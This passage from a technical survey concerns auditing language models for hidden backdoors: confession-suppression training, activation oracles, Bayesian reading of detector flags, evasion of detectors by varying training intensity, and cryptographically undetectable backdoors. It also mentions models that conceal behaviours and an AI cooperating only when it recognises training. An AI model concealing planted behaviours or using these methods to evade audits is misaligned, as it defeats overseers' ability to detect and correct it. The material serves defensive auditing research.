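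In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the same Llama model 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts. Many of the altered models readily described their behaviour when asked. The researchers then collected the questions that had led to these confessions and trained the models to answer them without revealing anything. The models confessed much less often but kept the behaviours. A confession is therefore useful evidence, but an attacker can train a model not to give one.

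An agent then questioned the 56 resulting models and made ten guesses about each. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the suspect model completed them outside the usual chat format.

How the researchers planted the behaviour made a large difference. Half the models had learned it from documents that described it, and the other half from conversations that demonstrated it. The text-completion tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those also had the stronger concealment training. This difference is plausible because a model trained on descriptions has already learned sentences about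 itself that it can repeat. Most backdoors are planted with poisoned question-and-answer pairs, which are demonstrations, so they belong to the harder group.

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same kind of agent their adapter and reported a 59% success rate, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's advantage may be only about one percentage point.

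A guess in these tests can also count as correct without including the condition for the behaviour. One behaviour was to give overly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to anyone else. Under the grading instructions that Shenoy and colleagues publish, a description can be correct if it captures the kind of behaviour but not its exact scope. A report that the model is too positive could therefore count as correct without naming the audience, which is the part that corresponds to a trigger.

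In a separate test, the adapter reported this behaviour and one other in 22% and 26% of answers, although ordinary questioning never revealed either. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the researchers trained the adapter on a model that already had the behaviour. Any adapter made for a base model that was backdoored before release would have the same disadvantage.

### Turning activations into text

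An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation v into the oracle's own residual stream h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length as h:

> h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖

The question follows in ordinary language. The training data had about a million examples, with questions on topics such as the contents of a system prompt, whether a statement was true, or which words came before the activation.

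In Karvonen and colleagues' closest test to a hidden trigger, a model receives an ordinary question and an encoded instruction in the same prompt, and follows the instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. But the instruction was already in the prompt, so the test resembles reading a trigger from a triggered prompt, which an auditor doesn't have. They also warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and doesn't express uncertainty.

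Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the suspect model made it worse at recovering what the model was hiding. They trained models to use a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model's activations recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret word.

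A simple probe could still detect the word inside the failing oracle, so the oracle had received the information but had learned not to report it. A plausible explanation is that the word was present in every training example, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The same could happen with a trigger topic if someone trained an oracle on an already backdoored model. An auditor should therefore prefer an oracle trained on a clean model related to the suspect one, if such a model exists.

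Bersia and Gaintseva also mention Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026), in which one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from that description. The rebuilding step might help catch wrong descriptions, since they should produce poor reconstructions. The method still needs a prompt on which the trigger, or some trace of it, is active.

### Testing a proposed trigger

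The methods differ in what the defender must suspect and in whether they test their own proposals.

| Method | What the defender must suspect | What it proposes | How the proposal is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working backwards with an SAE | The answer, nearly word for word | A short list of concepts | The auditor writes prompts that combine them |
| Reinforcement learning | The behaviour, well enough to judge it | A string | Automatically, by its success rate |
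| Self-description adapter | Nothing specific | A sentence about the behaviour, rarely with the right condition | The auditor tests it separately |
| Activation oracle | Nothing specific, but the question matters | An answer in words | The auditor tests it separately |

The defender can test any proposed condition by running prompts that meet it, which would immediately expose an invented password. Hughes and colleagues count a trigger as found if it produces the behaviour at a high rate across a set of test prompts. When the proposed trigger is a string, an ordinary jailbreak can also meet this standard. A proposed meaning allows a stricter test, because the defender can reword a prompt without changing its meaning, or change its meaning slightly while keeping most of the wording. If the trigger is the topic of fruit, prompts about mangoes and orchards should produce the behaviour, and prompts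 about vegetables should not.

The two approaches could be combined. An auditor could use an adapter to identify the behaviour without a prior guess, then work backwards from the behaviour to the condition. But an adapter produces a description, such as "I comply with harmful requests", while SAE attribution needs an exact answer. Qin and colleagues suggest replacing the answer with a signal inside the model, such as the direction associated with refusal, so that the gradient shows which concepts weaken refusal in general. That would remove the need for a fixed reply, but a concept that weakens refusal wouldn't necessarily be the trigger.

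## What does a verdict of "backdoored" or "clean" prove?

An auditor who finds a trigger and watches it work has seen the conditional behaviour directly. Most detectors only compute a score and compare it with a threshold. How much their verdict proves depends on their error rates and on how common backdoors are among the models they scan.

The Lazarus detector from Zeng and colleagues flags 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. If a hub scans 10,000 models and 10 of them contain a Lazarus edit, the detector will flag about nine of those and 969 clean ones, so only about one flagged model in 107 has an edit. The effect of a flag follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

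> odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate)

Here the ratio is about 9.4, so a flag on the hub raises the probability of an edit from 0.1% to 0.9%. The 0.1% assumes ten edited models, and the probability after a flag is higher when there are other grounds for suspicion. If a model comes from an account that has distributed malware, and the auditor puts the chance of an edit at 10% before the scan, a flag raises it to 51%.

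A flagged model on the hub would be more likely edited than clean only if the detector's false positive rate were below about 0.09%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on 31 clean models and it flagged three, so its true false positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%, which would mean between 200 and 2,600 false alarms on the hub.

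The detection rate applies only to Lazarus edits. The detector looks for neurons in the last feed-forward layer with unusually large or small weights, or with an output vector that lines up with a single token. All the edited models were variants of three base models, and variants of the same base were in both the training and test sets. If nine of the hub's ten backdoored models instead had semantic backdoors from fine-tuning, which needn't produce these patterns, the detector would probably find the one Lazarus edit and flag about one of the other nine by accident.

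A second check on the flagged models would help. Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra inspect each model's weights for up to two hours, without a clean version for comparison. It identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones. If its mistakes were independent of the detector's, running it on the 978 flagged models would leave about seven edited models and nine clean ones still flagged. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because two of the detector's five measurements came from studying how a language model recognised the edits.

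### The same bias without an attacker

A confirmed Lazarus edit is strong evidence of tampering, because ordinary training is unlikely to turn a few dormant neurons into a chain that writes one command. A confirmed semantic backdoor is weaker evidence. A model may be hostile to one politician because an attacker trained it on slanted answers, because a careless developer collected mostly hostile articles, or because a campaign group openly fine-tuned it for its own staff.

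If all three used the same examples and training method, they would produce the same range of possible weights. The ratio in Bayes' rule would then be exactly 1, and examining the weights could not change the odds that an attacker was responsible. Real datasets will differ, so the ratio won't be exactly 1. An attacker may add neutral answers about other politicians to keep the bias narrow. But a company that wants its chatbot to promote only its own products might also add neutral answers about competitors' products.

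In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about image classifiers. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained classifier then tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. No training label was wrong, and cats in hats could easily occur in an ordinary dataset. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a normally trained classifier output "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. They conclude that a detector can't separate planted triggers from natural features without some assumption about the data or the attack.

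Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be how well a model performs, on average, on examples with a certain feature when exactly k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

> s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few pictures of a rare dog breed greatly improve a model's performance on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. A few more pictures with sky in them make little difference. The earlier figures for virtual prompt injection show how strength can change with k. The first 26 poisoned examples each raised the share of negative answers about Joe Biden by about one percentage point, the next 26 by about half a point, and the following 468 by about a hundredth of a point.

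Khaddaj and colleagues defend the assumption that the planted feature is the strongest by arguing that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. This makes sense if the danger is that someone will exploit the feature, but less so for a slant against one politician, which can do harm even if the model has many stronger tendencies. Measuring strength also requires the training data and a great deal of training. In one demonstration, the researchers trained 100,000 small image models on random halves of a dataset.

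A programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, ran into the same problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "natural trojans" for harmful shortcuts that a model learns from data nobody has tampered with. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. One clean image classifier performed very differently on pictures of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times. The researchers had searched many time windows for the largest difference, so they treat this result as exploratory.

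One proposed test is to measure these weaknesses in many clean models and check whether detectors raise more false alarms on the weaker ones. If they do, some false alarms would reflect real flaws wrongly attributed to a backdoor. The public models that RAVEN flagged for their fixed views on climate policy and surveillance may be examples.

### Does intent matter to the defender?

Someone deciding whether to use a model may not need to know where its bias came from. A biased answer about a politician misleads readers equally whether the bias was planted or accidental, and others can exploit an accidental flaw once they discover it. If the behaviour is unacceptable, the verdict is enough to reject the model.

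Intent matters more if the defender wants to repair the model and keep using it. An attacker who planted one backdoor may have planted others, and may have anticipated the repair and the tests that follow it, whereas an accidental bias gives little reason to suspect a hidden command. The remedy can also differ. Reese and colleagues write that unlearning sometimes removes planted backdoors, but that natural ones require better training data or broader work on bias and alignment.

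Evidence of intent has to come mostly from outside the model, such as training records or the supplier's description of the fine-tune. A control model trained on the same topics can show that the slanted answers caused a signal, but not who wanted those answers. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of where a model came from and how it was fine-tuned. A signed model can still be unsafe, but the records would expose any changes made after signing and identify who vouched for the model.

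### What passing a scan rules out

About 9,022 of the hub's 10,000 models would pass the Lazarus scan, and about one of them would have an edit. This sounds reassuring mainly because 99.9% of the models were clean to begin with. The odds after a pass are

> odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

When this detector passes a model, the odds that the model has a Lazarus edit fall by a factor of about ten. Zeng and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 in the same way as GPT-6 Astra. A "clean" verdict from Opus only roughly halves the odds, because Opus labeled 47 of the 114 edited models clean, along with 96 of the 103 clean ones. Astra never labeled a model clean, and gave no decision on 102 of the 103 clean models.

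These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but an attacker can change it. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, did this by adjusting ordinary training settings. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa using two classification datasets. One consisted of film reviews and the other, HSOL, of hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained the backdoors at three intensities:

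| Training | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the attack success rate reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The researchers tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger, while the Meta Classifier uses simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average and maximum. The Meta Classifier learned from 100 models trained with typical settings, half of them backdoored.

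All three had done fairly well on 140 models from a standard benchmark, detecting 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored ones, respectively. In 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector on the new models, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. The Meta Classifier's detection rate on the hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the film-review backdoors even after moderate training.

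Conservative and aggressive training defeat detectors in different ways. In the case Yan, Mo and colleagues examined, the loss at the real trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training but 5.0 after conservative training, so the search could reach the right trigger without identifying it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and similar strings gave the search almost no gradient to follow. Aggressive training also changed the weights so much that their statistics no longer resembled those of the Meta Classifier's training examples.

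On the benchmark, a pass from PICCOLO divided the odds of a backdoor by about five. If an attacker pushes the detection rate to zero, a pass is no evidence that the model is clean. If the detector also flags some clean models, a pass slightly raises the odds of a backdoor, because every backdoored model passes and some clean ones don't. The researchers suggest training detectors on backdoors of varying intensity. They tested only one small model and no text generation, so their figures don't directly apply to semantic backdoors in chatbots. Khaddaj and colleagues note that attackers have also trained models to evade detectors that read activations.

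### Backdoors that no practical audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors would go undetected in any practical audit if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

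They compare an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that returns a model and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

> | P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) |

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows, where n sets the strength of the cryptography. The two probabilities are the test's detection rate and false positive rate. If they are practically equal, neither a flag nor a pass changes the odds.

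The first proof concerns an auditor who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. A simplified version of the backdoor divides the input's numbers into n groups and checks whether each group has an even or odd count of numbers that are at least zero. It activates if the results match a secret pattern. With 128 groups, an input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching by accident, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. Someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

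An auditor could read that pattern from the weights, so the full version uses a digital signature. The attacker has a private key for creating signatures, and the model contains only the public key for checking them. The model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. This works for any model, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, an assumption on which much of modern cryptography depends. Even an auditor with the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check itself is easy to discover in the weights.

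The second proof covers an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer,

> h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Honest training draws the vectors gᵢ at random and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers, drawing the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden periodic pattern. Adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers, so spectral signatures and every other efficient test would fail.

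This second proof doesn't cover today's language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that it requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, and a pre-trained model's weights don't. Other researchers have extended undetectable backdoors to some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, but this technique is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee that holds however much computing power the auditor has.

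### A game between attacker and defender

A defender who can't recognise a backdoored model might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. They use a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
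2. A random draw from that distribution gives the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to decide which it is.

The defender can examine the function completely but can't compare it with the other one. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing f, defence could be impossible. Suppose that every function in the class returns "yes" for exactly one input. The attacker could choose an f that returns "yes" for x* and an f* that returns "yes" for some other random input. In both cases, the defender would receive a function that returns "yes" for one random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. Choosing x* at random after f prevents this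 strategy.

The defender can then label m − 1 random inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from them, and use it to predict the answer for the input in question. After repeating this with fresh samples, the defender raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. If m is about 1/(5ε), each sample has at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which f and f* differ, so the learned functions usually reflect the original.

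The number of examples needed to learn depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of answers. With enough repetitions, the defender wins with a probability of at least about

> 1 − 3d/m ≈ 1 − 15dε

If d is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, the formula gives 99.85%. If it changes one in a thousand, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. No strategy can do much better in the worst case, because defence is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. For a network with billions of weights, d could easily be in the billions.

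This strategy can take impractically long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class too. Some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because obfuscation can hide a backdoor in such circuits.

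Defence is easier for decision trees. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more tests deep. Suppose a backdoor changes the answer on one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. The depths of the leaves that x* reaches in the original and backdoored trees must then add up to at least 40. Because x* is random, its leaf in the original tree is almost certainly shallow, so its leaf in the backdoored tree must be deep, and the defender only has to check that depth.

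Monitors that look for unusual activity inside a language model rest on a similar hope, but a similar check can fail on other functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simpler formula on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so the trigger produces nothing rare at any single gate, and a monitor that checked the gates one by one would miss it.

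### Why a topic fits neither theory

A semantic trigger breaks assumptions in both sets of proofs. For a backdoor to be undetectable in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense, the inputs that activate it must have "vanishing density" among ordinary inputs. Questions about a well-known politician are too common to meet this condition. If one prompt in a thousand is about that politician, a sample of about 3,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt, by the earlier sampling calculation. There is also no secret key, since anyone can activate the backdoor by asking about the topic.

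The impossibility proofs therefore don't show that this kind of backdoor is undetectable. In the theory, though, the auditor can know what honest training produces, which would make a slanted answer easier to recognise. Someone who downloads a large language model usually can't repeat its training to find out.

Christiano and colleagues' guarantee for the defender doesn't apply either, because an attacker who wants to damage a politician chooses the topic deliberately, and the topic covers far more inputs than the guarantee allows. Even the decision-tree defence would fail against a backdoor that changes one answer in a thousand. The depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the two trees would only have to add up to 10, so each could be an ordinary leaf five questions deep.

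Without the random trigger, it also becomes hard again to tell a planted bias from a natural one. If the attacker can choose the topic first, nothing in the game determines whether the neutral model or the hostile one was the original. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their motivating application, an AI system that cooperates only when it recognises signs of training. No attacker inserts that behaviour, and nothing makes its trigger random. They consider learning-based defences unsatisfying here because a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour.

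An attacker can regain some secrecy by requiring a rare phrase as well as the topic, but ordinary users would then almost never activate the backdoor.

For a broad topic, an auditor can report a measured limit instead of calling the model "clean". If 30,000 random prompts produce no hostile answers about any politician, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 prompts of that kind would produce one. The limit covers only behaviour the reviewer would recognise, and only the mix of prompts tested. If the trigger is an election that hasn't happened yet, today's prompts may never mention it, and the limit won't hold for next year's prompts.
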